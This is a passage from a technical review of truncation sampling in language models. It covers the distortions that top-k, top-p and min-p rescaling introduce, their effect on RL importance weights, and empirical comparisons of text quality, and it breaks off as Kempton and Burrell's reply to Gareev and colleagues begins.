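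When a model is more certain, the distortion depends more on the number of open choices in a text than on its length, so the distortion isn't necessarily negligible.

### The settings people get

Most people never choose a sampling rule, so the defaults matter. These come from the inference software, which runs the model, and from a configuration file that the model's maker publishes with the weights. According to *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults*, a reference page for Modular's MAX inference software, the user's own values take priority, followed by the model's file and then the software's defaults. Hugging Face's Transformers library follows the same pattern, and its default top-k of 50 applies only if the model's file does not set another value. Transformers also uses greedy decoding until someone switches sampling on.

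Software defaults differ widely. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, deletes no tokens unless a user or a model's file turns truncation on. MAX also deletes none by default, according to Modular's *SamplingParams*. Programs for running models at home truncate more by default. Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for the server that comes with llama.cpp, lists all three rules as active, and Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists two as active.

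| Software | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, with sampling on | 1.0 | 50 | off | off |
| vLLM | 1.0 | off | off | off |
| Modular MAX | 1.0 | off | off | off |
| llama.cpp server | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | off |

vLLM's and MAX's own defaults are pure sampling, which has no local normalisation distortion. Transformers' default is top-k at 50, for which Kempton and Burrell's table lists a median factor of 26.

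The distortion in the two home programs is harder to estimate because they combine several rules. Top-p's main advantage is a high minimum on the probability it retains, which keeps its distortion small. It loses this guarantee when top-k runs first, as in llama.cpp's default order. At a step with 100 equally likely tokens, top-p at 0.95 would retain 95% of the probability, but if top-k has already cut the list to 40 tokens, at most 40% remains. This problem is limited to steps where more than 40 tokens are plausible.

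Ollama and llama.cpp also lower the temperature to 0.8. At 0.86, Kempton and Burrell found a median factor of 390, and they expect a larger one at 0.7 or 0.8, which they consider more usual. In both programs, the temperature may well distort the odds between texts more than the cut-off rules do. llama.cpp applies the temperature last, so changing it does not change which tokens the cut-off rules keep.

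Alibaba recommends sampling from its open-weight Qwen models with k = 20, out of a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, according to Price and colleagues. The theoretical ceiling on the distortion at this setting is 8.9 nats per token. Kempton and Burrell found median factors of 18,000 for k = 5 and 26 for k = 50, although a post-trained Qwen model's predictions are surely more concentrated than Llama 2's were. Price and colleagues also found that the allowed set changes slightly between requests, because calculations on a busy server vary and tokens near the cut-off move in and out of the top 20. The number of different tokens that ever make the list stays well below twice k.

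Commercial services vary too. Price and colleagues write that interfaces to language models typically let users specify k. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* (2025) lists top-p as optional but notes that the available settings may vary by model. The Gemini guide for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gives a default top-p of 0.95. If a service neither offers such a setting nor documents how it samples, an outsider cannot tell from the interface whether it truncates.

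### Training on truncated text

Truncation also causes a problem in reinforcement learning, where the product of Z appears in the training calculations. The model writes several answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. Writing the answers is slow, so trainers use each batch for several updates. From the second update on, the answers come from an older version of the model.

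Importance weights correct for this. Each token's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it, so a token that is now twice as likely counts double. The correction works only if the denominator is the probability with which the sampler drew the token and both probabilities are defined over the same set of possible tokens.

Truncation breaks both conditions if the software mishandles it. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.45 and top-p retains 0.9 of the total, so the sampler draws the token with probability 0.5. If the training software then computes the current model's probability over the whole vocabulary, the weight is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. It should be 1, because the model has not changed yet. In general, the weight is wrong by a factor of Z, the retained total, at each step, and by the product of the Z values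 over a whole text.

The errors are modest under top-p but can be severe under top-k. At the flat step in the first section, where 100 tokens had probability 0.01 and top-k kept three, the weight would be 0.03. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, limits how far a weight can move the model. At 0.03, with any usual limit, its formula gives a token in an above-average answer 3% of its proper influence and a token in a below-average answer none.

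DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's open models, describes the problem and a remedy. DeepSeek truncates during training because otherwise the model would sometimes draw extremely unlikely tokens and then learn from them. But truncation gives the old and current models different sets of possible tokens, which violates the principles of importance sampling and makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore stores the set of allowed tokens at every position when the model writes an answer, and during training removes all other tokens from the current model's distribution. Once both distributions are rescaled over the same tokens, the weight in the example is 0.5/0.5 = 1, as it should be.

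Storing the sets is necessary because the current model's top-p set may differ from the old model's. A token that the old model drew might now fall below the cut-off, and its weight would be zero. DeepSeek reports that combining top-p with stored sets keeps the model's language consistent during training.

Another of DeepSeek's safeguards drops a below-average answer from training if the current model has moved too far from the one that wrote it. The test uses the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the current one, averaged over the answer's tokens. If the old probability is the rescaled one and the current one is not, truncation alone raises this average by up to 0.105 at a top-p of 0.9. The software could then discard an answer even if the model had not changed.

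The stored sets make the weights consistent but do not bring q closer to q*. Both the old and the current probabilities still come from rescaling at each step, so the rewards apply to the truncated sampler's distorted output. A model trained this way learns to write well under truncation, and running it later with pure sampling draws from a distribution that was never scored directly during training.

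## Does deleting unlikely tokens prevent incoherent text or cause it?

The measurements so far concern rescaling. Deleting tokens is supposed to solve a separate problem, which is that a model may write something no person would write at that point.

### The risk in the tail

At most steps a language model gives most of the probability to a few tokens and almost none to each of tens of thousands of others, which form the tail of the distribution. Together, though, the tail tokens can hold a noticeable share. Suppose that tokens that would spoil the text hold 2% of the probability at every step. Pure sampling then has only a 0.98²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1.8%, of producing 200 tokens without drawing one. On average the first bad token comes at the 50th position, and the model predicts everything after it from a text that includes it.

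The chance of sampling at least one unlikely token grows with the length of the text. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the tail of unlikely tokens holds only 0.1% of the probability at each step, but a 200-token text has about an 18% chance of containing a tail token.

These calculations assume that every token carries the same risk. The same assumption underlies the more general argument that long outputs are bound to fail, and *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) objects to it there because observed errors are sparse and fall into a few recurring types. Dropping the assumption changes the results here a lot. If bad tokens hold 4% of the probability in half of all texts and none in the other half, the average is still 2%, but half of the texts contain no bad tokens.

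The argument also assumes that one bad token ruins the rest of the text. Experiments can test that.

### GPT-2 with and without a cut-off

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model that OpenAI trained on web text. They gave it the openings of web documents it had not seen in training, up to 40 tokens each, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method.

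| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A value of 12 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 12 equally likely ones. If GPT-2 had learned human writing exactly, its pure samples would have the same perplexity as human text, because both would come from the same distribution. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the gap between 22.73 for pure samples and 12.38 for human text must come from the model, which puts too much probability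 on tokens that people rarely write.

The loop column counts texts that end with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Looping is a serious problem only for the methods that aim for high-probability text.

For each method's HUSE score, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then tried to tell the method's texts from human ones using only these ratings and the probability the model gave each text. The score is high when the classifier fails. Top-p at 0.95 scored best. But top-k at 40, close to the default in today's software, scored far below pure sampling, and its texts were much more predictable than human writing.

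At first both truncated methods scored almost zero on this test, although people liked their texts, because a truncated sampler gives probability zero to any human text that contains a deleted token. Holtzman and colleagues therefore generated the texts for this test from a mixture of 90% truncated distribution and 10% original distribution. Under top-p at 0.95 the tail holds up to 5% of the probability, so the mixture still gave it up to 0.5% at each step. Up to 63% of 200-token texts would then contain at least one token that top-p deletes. These texts got the highest score of any method, so a stray tail token did not usually ruin them, and it was enough to make the tail ten times less likely.

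Other tests on GPT-2 and its successors mostly show that a cut-off helps. In *Decoding Game*, Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024) prompted six models with the first 35 tokens of 5,000 web articles and generated continuations of up to 256 tokens. They measured how close these were to the human continuations with MAUVE, an automatic score between 0 and 1 that compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones.

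| Model | MAUVE, pure sampling | MAUVE, top-p | Perplexity, pure sampling | Perplexity, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.845 | 0.923 | 62.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.848 | 0.945 | 48.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.931 | 0.954 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.942 | 0.955 | 23.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.798 | 0.806 | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.813 | 0.853 | 44.5 | 6.5 |

Top-p beats pure sampling on every model, though the lead is small on the larger ones. The comparison favored top-p because Chen and colleagues picked the threshold with the best MAUVE score for each model, and pure sampling has no setting to pick. The perplexity gap did not close as models grew, and the perplexity of Llama 2's pure samples was almost seven times that of human text.

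Pure sampling seems to do more harm as texts get longer, as the tail-risk calculation predicts. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* lists MAUVE scores for much longer texts, up to 1,024 words, from the same GPT-2 models. Pure sampling scores 0.589 for GPT-2 Small and 0.373 for Medium, against 0.878 and 0.915 for top-p. These scores come from a different set-up than those for the shorter texts, so length may not explain all of the difference.

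All these comparisons are between truncated sampling and the unaltered model, so they measure the combined effect of deleting tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities at each step. A good result for top-p does not show which of the two caused it.

### Three theories of the tail

Why would a model that predicts text so well put too much probability on bad tokens? Hewitt and colleagues blame the way models train. Training penalises a model by −ln p(a) whenever token a appears and the model gave it probability p(a). That penalty grows without limit as p(a) approaches zero, so the safe strategy is to keep a little probability on everything. They describe the result as a mixture:

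p(a | h) = λ × true(a | h) + (1 − λ) × smoothing(a | h)

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The purpose of truncation is then to find and delete the tokens whose probability comes only from smoothing.

Their demonstration uses a 5-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last four in its training text. Without smoothing, it writes locally coherent text because every five-word sequence it produces occurred in training. When its predictions are mixed with a uniform distribution, it writes nonsense once it draws a word from the uniform part. The new four-word context never occurred in training, so the model has no counts to use and draws the next word from the uniform distribution too. The argument that one bad token spoils the rest therefore holds for this model. A neural network can make reasonable predictions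 in contexts it has never seen, so it should recover more often.

On this account, top-p cuts too much where the model is most certain. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p threshold of 0.95 deletes every other word, even if one has a probability of 3%. After "My name", it keeps only "is" and deletes "was". Smoothing can't explain a probability as high as 3%, because even a total of 20% spread evenly over 50,000 tokens gives each one only 0.000004. Hewitt and colleagues propose eta-sampling, which keeps every token above a small fixed probability and lowers that cut-off when the distribution is flat. People who read the endings of documents of at least 900 tokens preferred it to top-p by 53% to 40%, and 6% called it a tie.

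*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that deleting unlikely tokens can remove every token whose true probability is zero. Suppose the model gives each token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The tokens that could really occur then receive at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any token that could not. Deleting every token at or below that level therefore keeps only tokens that could really occur.

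The proof is sound, but its conditions are strict. If the model might give some token half its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.5, which deletes every token at any step where none is that likely. The proof covers a threshold of 0.0003, one of those Hewitt and colleagues tried, only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than 0.03%, and no real model is that accurate. A non-zero true probability is also weak evidence that a token is a good choice, since many rare continuations are bad.

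Finlayson and colleagues trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck. Before each token, a model computes a list of numbers (about 700 to 1,200 in the GPT-2 models they used) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of 50,000 tokens. A distribution over 50,000 tokens has 49,999 numbers that can vary freely, so the model can't represent most distributions exactly and instead produces a nearby one, with errors on some tokens.

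Because the matrix is known, we can work out which tokens those errors might affect. Finlayson and colleagues test whether the model could have produced the same output if a token's true probability were zero, and delete the token if so. In their toy example with three tokens at 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, this deletes the token at 0.33 and keeps the one at 0.17. A cut-off can't do that because it always deletes the least likely tokens first. The gains on GPT-2 were modest, with readers preferring the new method to eta-sampling by 43% to 38% at one setting and by 48% to 47% at another.

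More recent work suggests that the bottleneck matters less than it did, but flat steps are hard for other reasons. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that in an idealised model, representing any choice among k equally likely tokens requires a list of at least 2k numbers. By that measure, a list of 1,000 can handle 500 equally likely words, and a list of 4,000 can handle 2,000. They also show that a step with k equally likely continuations uses about k times as much of the model's capacity as a step with one, and that the model learns it more slowly. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models with the counts in their training data and likewise finds that they struggle to represent real uncertainty, even with many examples to learn from.

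This is a problem for eta-sampling and any other rule that becomes more lenient when the distribution is flat. Hewitt and colleagues justified the leniency by assuming that a model spreads its probability widely only when it has seen good evidence for many continuations. They called this probably their most tenuous assumption, and the newer results are evidence against it.

The third theory, from Chen and colleagues, treats writing as a game between two players and makes no claim about where the errors come from. Strategist chooses the distribution for the next token. Nature, who knows that choice, then picks any distribution within a distance ε of the model's to be the true one. Strategist tries to make the drawn token's log-probability under the true distribution high, and Nature tries to make it low.

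If Strategist puts any probability on a token that the model rates at ε or below, Nature can set that token's true probability to zero. Because the score is logarithmic, Strategist's score is then minus infinity. The best strategy therefore deletes all such tokens and, to a first approximation, rescales the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Chen and colleagues show that only a logarithmic score leads to proportional rescaling.

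How much this justifies top-k or top-p depends on two features of the game. The whole result relies on the infinite penalty, which is much harsher than a reader's reaction to one odd word. The derivation also covers only a single step. Solving the game for a whole text takes computation that grows exponentially with the text's length, so Chen and colleagues solve it step by step. They prove that this is the best worst-case strategy among those with "no foresight", which ignore what the model would predict later on. The proof doesn't cover samplers that look ahead, such as one that draws from q*. Proportional rescaling was also not the best choice in their experiments, where their sampler usually scored highest when it flattened the surviving probabilities as a temperature of about 2 would.

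### What a cut-off gives up

Deleting unlikely tokens removes good texts along with bad ones, which Meister and colleagues describe as trading recall for precision. Precision is the share of a model's output that people might plausibly have written, and recall is the share of human writing that the model could produce. Training favors recall, because the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that appears in the training text. Users mostly care about precision, because they remember a bad answer but don't notice the good answers that the model could never give.

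To test this, they applied five sampling methods at many settings to two sizes of GPT-2 and a small GPT-Neo model. They compared each altered next-token distribution with human text and with the predictions of GPT-J, a model about 50 times the size of the smallest ones. As they expected, heavier truncation improved their measure of precision and worsened their measure of recall. The best MAUVE scores came from intermediate settings, not the most precise ones. They ran no human evaluation, and for part of their evidence they used agreement with another language model as a measure of quality.

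The coherence gained by truncation is not always worth the lost variety. *SOL* (2026), which introduces a new measure of the distance between sets of texts, tests GPT-2 XL with and without a prompt. When the model continued a human opening, top-p at 0.95 brought its output closer to human text, raising MAUVE from 0.941 to 0.961. When it had no prompt, pure sampling was closer, at 0.883 against 0.874, and the new measure gave the same ranking. This is probably because a text with no prompt can be about anything, so losing variety matters more.

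Finlayson and colleagues found that people preferred a heavily truncated version of their method to a less truncated one by 50% to 42%, but pointed out that someone who sees a single text per method can't judge diversity, which truncation reduces. Human ratings of coherence therefore tend to favour truncation more than a full comparison with human writing would.

### Bad tokens that survive

Truncation rules keep or delete a token based on how likely it is, regardless of what text can follow it. Suppose a model writing rhymed verse ends a line with "orange". The word may be likely enough in that line for top-k, top-p and min-p all to keep it. But nothing rhymes with it, so at the end of the next line the model has only poor words to choose from, whichever ones truncation deletes. Poets plan ahead, so a model that had learned perfectly from them would seldom end the first line with "orange".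 A real model may not have learned this, and truncation does not correct the problem.

The same problem affects factual accuracy. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studies cases in which a model has learned the right answer but starts a wrong one. In base models, the wrong first token had an average probability of about 0.3, ranging from 0.26 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.33 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In instruction-tuned models, this probability rose with size. The study used greedy decoding, so the wrong token was the most likely one at that step. Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the most likely token, and rescaling raises its probability. At a top-p of 0.9, a wrong token at 0.30 can rise to 0.33.

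The peaked step in the first section showed that a fixed k can keep bad tokens even when the model is nearly certain, and over a long text the risk adds up. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.98 and the top 50 tokens together have 0.995. Top-k at 50 raises the right token's probability only to 0.98/0.995, or 0.985. Over 200 such steps, top-k avoids every wrong token only 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for pure sampling. Top-p at 0.95 would keep only the right token. Raising k to keep more good words at flat steps also lets in more bad tokens at peaked ones. Holtzman and colleagues needed k = 640 to match the perplexity of human text. That setting lets in hundreds of bad tokens at every step where one word is obviously right.

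On reasoning tasks, one can check which tokens are bad by comparing the model's ranking with a worked solution. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. When the top token had a probability above 0.8, it matched the solution 90.7% of the time, and the second most likely token matched 3.9% of the time. When no token was clearly the most likely, even the top one was often wrong, and answers with more such steps were less accurate. Li and colleagues then sampled from the full distribution only at the least certain steps and took the top token everywhere else. This did not improve a majority vote over many answers.

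Top-p and min-p keep the most tokens when the distribution is flat. Whether that is a mistake depends on the task. In a story, a flat distribution may mean that many words would fit, while in a calculation it more often means that the model has failed to identify the right token. A truncation rule that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish these cases.

### Do recent models still need it?

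The answer depends largely on temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, one token is the obvious choice and each of 50,000 others is a ten-millionth as likely. The others together hold 0.5% of the probability. They hold 17% at temperature 1.3 and 0.0005% at 0.7, where one is unlikely to appear except in a very long text. A lower temperature therefore protects against this kind of tail without deleting any tokens.

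La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran the most thorough recent test. He used thirteen open-weight instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, including releases from 2026, on 50 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 50 harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, so he tested 0.7 and 1.0, plus 1.3 to go beyond that range.

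Six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3. The share of their responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, and they did not give more wrong answers. La Rosa had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, classify a sample of responses without telling it the temperature. It labelled all of Llama 3.1 8B's over-long responses at 1.3 as degenerate, and all those at 0.7 as coherent but cut short. For three of the six models, the responses that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as those from greedy decoding.

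We would expect this pattern if text stays coherent until something derails it and then never recovers. The effect of answer length also fits this explanation. In a further test up to temperature 2.0, each of three models collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro, where answers are about twice as long, than on the maths problems. Truncation mostly fixed the problem. For every model and task, the best truncation rule at temperature 1.3 brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7, though La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results.

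At ordinary temperatures, he found that truncation helped very little. On the six models that kept their accuracy and went through the full comparison, the largest gain from any truncation rule in 96 comparisons at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points, though a gain of up to 9 points is still statistically possible. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had already lost 8 points on MMLU-Pro by temperature 1.0 and gained about 11 with min-p.

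A typical MMLU-Pro answer is about 400 tokens long. If a single tail token ruined an answer and truncation saved no more than 4% of answers, the tail would have to hold less than about 0.01% of the probability at each step, 200 times less than the 2% in the opening calculation. If the tail holds more than that, these models must be able to recover after sampling a tail token.

Smaller models still benefit from truncation at temperature 1. Li and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and took a majority vote over 32 answers. It got 38.6% of GSM8K problems right with pure sampling, 41.9% with top-k, 43.6% with top-p and 46.6% with min-p. On Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, min-p almost doubled the score, from 16.2% to 31.7%.

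So the tail is still unreliable, but instruction-tuned models with a few billion parameters or more seldom draw from it at the temperatures people use, at least when a question has one right answer. La Rosa did not test open-ended writing, the task researchers invented truncation for. A brief check of one model in its step-by-step "thinking" mode also found a 10-point loss at the higher temperature. For base models writing freely, the evidence is older and less favourable to sampling without truncation. The newest base model in Chen and colleagues' comparison was Llama 2, from 2023, and its pure samples were still far less predictable than human writing.

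## Does the uneven rescaling itself make text worse?

One can isolate the effect of the rescaling by comparing q, which rescales at every step, with q*, which rescales once over whole texts, on the same allowed sets. In this comparison, Gareev and colleagues found that text from q* was worse, and concluded that the distortion in q may be useful. Kempton and Burrell found that q* did better, and they call the distortion a fundamental defect. Both results can be right because the groups held different things fixed and measured quality differently.

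### What top-k maximises

Kempton and Burrell start from a standard lemma in ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run averages. Take any probability distribution R over a finite set of texts. Of all the distributions μ over those texts, R itself gives the highest value of

entropy of μ + average of ln R(y) over texts y drawn from μ

For truncated sampling, R is q, and ln q(y) is ln p(y) minus the logarithm of the product of Z along y. Among all distributions over the surviving texts, top-k's q therefore maximises

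entropy + average of ln p(y) + average of ln(1 / product of Z along y)

Entropy is a proxy for diversity, and the log-likelihood, ln p(y), is a proxy for quality. The last term, the distortion term, rewards texts that pass through contexts where the rule deletes a lot of probability. Kempton and Burrell see no reasonable goal that this serves. The objective for top-p has the same form, and for temperature T the log-likelihood also gets a weight of 1/T. Rescaling only once, instead of at every step, removes the distortion term, so q* maximises entropy plus log-likelihood alone.

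The lemma holds for every distribution, so every sampler maximises some objective of this form. The argument therefore depends on the bonus being unwanted. If the deleted tokens are all errors and the model's other odds are right, as in the desmoothing interpretation of the four-symbol language, the human probability of a text y is p(y) divided by the product of its Z values, so the third term corrects the model's log-likelihood.

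The sum of the two proxies is the negative of the divergence from p, so splitting that divergence into deletion and rescaling, as before, shows how much the distortion costs:

entropy of q + average of ln p(y) = ln C − divergence of q from q*

For q* the divergence is zero and the sum is ln C. In the four-symbol language, the numbers in nats are as follows.

| Sampler | Entropy | Average log-likelihood | Sum |
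|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling, p | 1.038 | −1.038 | 0 |
| Step by step, q | 0.899 | −1.038 | −0.139 |
| Rescaled once, q* | 0.715 | −0.820 | −0.105 |

Pure sampling has the highest sum, because any deletion lowers C below 1. People still truncate because they will give up some diversity for quality, so it is more useful to compare the samplers' log-likelihoods at the same entropy. The table doesn't allow that comparison directly, since q is more diverse and q* produces more likely texts.

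To compare them at equal entropy, raise k for q* until its entropy matches that of q. A larger k only adds surviving texts, so C rises to some larger value C′. Subtracting one identity from the other, the average log-likelihood of q* is then higher by

ln(C′/C) + divergence of q from q*

Neither term can be negative, so q* does better whenever it needs a larger allowed set to match q's entropy. That happens when q* is less diverse than q at the same k, as it is in the table, but q* isn't always less diverse. In the earlier example with five binary digits, step-by-step rescaling puts half the probability on 00000, which gives q an entropy of 2.08 nats against 2.83 for q*. There, q* would need a smaller allowed set to match q's entropy, so C would fall and either sampler could do better.

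The larger k also brings back tokens that the smaller k removed, the very tokens truncation was meant to exclude. Neither proxy measures this drawback separately.

### A test on 15-token texts

Kempton and Burrell checked the prediction on Llama 2 7B, again with "The" as the only prompt. They generated 30 texts of 15 tokens at each setting, with k from 10 to 100 and top-p thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. They sampled from q* with full restarts, which are practical for texts this short. If a rule keeps 90% of the probability at each step, about one attempt in five succeeds. Globally rescaled temperature sampling rejected so many attempts that they couldn't test it at sensible temperatures.

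For both top-k and top-p, texts from q* tended to have a higher log-likelihood than texts from q at the same entropy.

Given the identity, this result mostly confirms that q* is less diverse than q at the same setting. It doesn't show that the texts read better, because log-likelihood was the only measure of quality and no one rated the texts. There were also only 30 samples per setting, and each was 15 tokens long, roughly one sentence, which is too short for loops or a loss of coherence to show.

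### The opposite result on Pythia

Gareev and colleagues wanted longer texts, so they used an approximate method called independent Metropolis–Hastings. It draws a text from the ordinary truncated sampler, then draws another and decides whether to switch to it. Their formula for the probability of switching simplifies to

the smaller of 1 and (product of Z along the new text) / (product of Z along the current text)

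The procedure therefore gradually moves towards texts for which the rule deleted little probability, undoing the boost that step-by-step rescaling gave the others. After 500 rounds, it returns its current text.

For each setting, they ran this 200 times, using 100,000 truncated texts of up to 512 tokens, and compared the 200 results with 200 ordinary truncated texts. They tested four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, eight values of k from 5 to 10,000 and eight top-p thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The only prompt was the end marker.

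A run can only return a text it has drawn. If the texts typical of q* come up less than once in 500 draws from q, most runs will miss them. Scores settled after about 100 rounds in the two settings that Gareev and colleagues checked, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the method had reached q*. When truncation is heavy, the method's output probably lies between q and q*.

Gareev and colleagues mainly used MAUVE, which reflects both the precision and the recall of a model's texts against human ones. A Kullback–Leibler divergence could measure either, but truncation gives many human texts zero probability, which can make the divergence infinite. MAUVE avoids this by measuring how far the human distribution and the model's each are from a blend of the two, as *GUARD* (2025), a paper on a different decoding method, explains. Changing the proportions of the blend traces a curve, and the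 score is the area under it. The score is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that barely overlap. The human texts came from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2.

They measured diversity with self-BLEU. BLEU scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the sampler's other texts as the references, so a high score means the texts are similar. These are the results for the largest model.

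| Setting | MAUVE, step by step | MAUVE, rescaled once | Self-BLEU, step by step | Self-BLEU, rescaled once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0.587 | 0.534 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Top-k, 10 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.0047 | 0.1365 |
| Top-k, 100 | 0.377 | 0.061 | 0.0015 | 0.0137 |
| Top-k, 1,000 | 0.489 | 0.154 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| Top-k, 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.431 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Top-p, 0.5 | 0.138 | 0.014 | 0.0021 | 0.1093 |
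| Top-p, 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 | 0.0008 | 0.0080 |
| Top-p, 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |

With no deletion the two methods are the same, so the gap between 0.587 and 0.534 is noise from scoring only 200 texts. The gaps at the middle settings are far larger. At k = 100, q scores 0.377 and q* scores 0.061, and the texts from q* are also much more like one another.

Neither method beat pure sampling on this model at any setting. These texts had no prompt, and GPT-2 XL also came closer to human text without truncation when it had no prompt. So the experiment shows that q beats q*, but not that either improves on the model.

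Gareev and colleagues also printed one sample per setting from the 1.4-billion-parameter model. At k = 50, ordinary truncated sampling produced the opening of a news report about Hurricane Dorian, and q* produced the first lines of a C header file. At k = 100, q* produced the licence notice of Kubernetes, a software project. They describe such output as less coherent, but a licence notice is coherent. Programmers have copied it so often that the model gives each token a probability close to 1, so top-k removes almost no probability.

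### Why the texts from q* scored badly

Gareev and colleagues offer three explanations: texts from q* are shorter, very likely texts are often poor, and q* favours loops.

Kempton and Burrell point out that for some settings the texts from q were almost four times as long as those from q*. To see how this can happen, suppose a model ends its text with probability 0.01 at every step, so that texts average 100 tokens, and a rule deletes 10% of the probability at each step but never the end marker. Step-by-step rescaling raises the chance of ending to 0.011, and the average falls to 90 tokens. Under q*, a text must survive another 10% cut for each extra token, and the average falls to about 9 tokens. So q* can keep the model's odds between any two surviving texts and still move the lengths much further from the model's own than q does.

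This also explains the drop at a top-p of 0.99, where q* scores half as much as q even though the rule deletes at most 1% of the probability at each step. Cutting 1% at every step leaves 60% of the probability after 50 tokens but only 0.6% after 512, so the odds of a 50-token text against a 512-token one rise by a factor of up to 100.

Human ratings support the claim that very likely texts are poor. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods, all from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, which for a 30-token text means an average probability of about 0.14 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this drop in quality at high likelihoods the likelihood trap. In one of their examples,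 a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 is gibberish, one at −86 is reasonable, and one at −23 copies the prompt.

Texts in the trap are rare in the model's own distribution. Fewer than 0.5% of the 30-token samples that Zhang and colleagues drew lay beyond the turning point. Rescaling once divides every surviving text's probability by C, so these texts can make up at most 0.5%/C of q*. If a rule keeps 90% of the probability at each of 30 steps, C is about 0.04 and the limit is about 12%. If it keeps 80%, the limit exceeds 100%, so repetitive texts could dominate. C shrinks as texts get longer, so the trap is a much greater danger for Gareev and colleagues' 512-token texts than for Kempton and Burrell's 15-token ones.

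Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, suggest why quality peaks in the middle. They treat −ln p(y) as the information in a text. Because text with too much information is hard to follow and text with too little is dull, they expect human-like text to carry about as much information as the model's samples do on average, which is the model's entropy. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write stories and used another model to summarise news. Five people rated each of 200 texts per decoding method on each task.

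The information content of highly rated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while poorly rated texts mostly had too little information. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy had higher average ratings than the rest. The pattern remained after dividing by length. Fewer than 5% of the texts had too much information, so the study provides little evidence about texts that are too unlikely.

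These results undermine log-likelihood as a measure of quality for truncated sampling, where Kempton and Burrell rely on it. A higher log-likelihood is an improvement if a sampler's texts are less predictable than human writing, but truncation often makes them more predictable, as it did for GPT-2 Large with k = 40 in Holtzman and colleagues' test. Making such texts more likely would move them further from human writing. Kempton and Burrell acknowledge that the proxies are imperfect, and cite Zhang and colleagues' graph as evidence that log-likelihood tracks quality except when it is very high.

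Finally, rescaling only once makes loops more likely than rescaling at every step does. When a model repeats a phrase, it tends to give each next token a probability near 1, so the allowed set holds almost all the probability and Z stays close to 1. If Z is 0.99 throughout a 100-token loop and 0.9 throughout an ordinary text of the same length, step-by-step rescaling multiplies the odds of the ordinary text against the loop by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Under q*, which rescales only once, those odds stay as the model gave them. The bonus that Kempton and Burrell object to therefore acts as a penalty on loops, but also on other predictable text, including good text.

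### Same cut-off or same diversity

After a reviewer pointed out the conflicting paper by Gareev and colleagues, Kempton and Burrell replied to it in an appendix. They accept its results but dispute the interpretation on three grounds.

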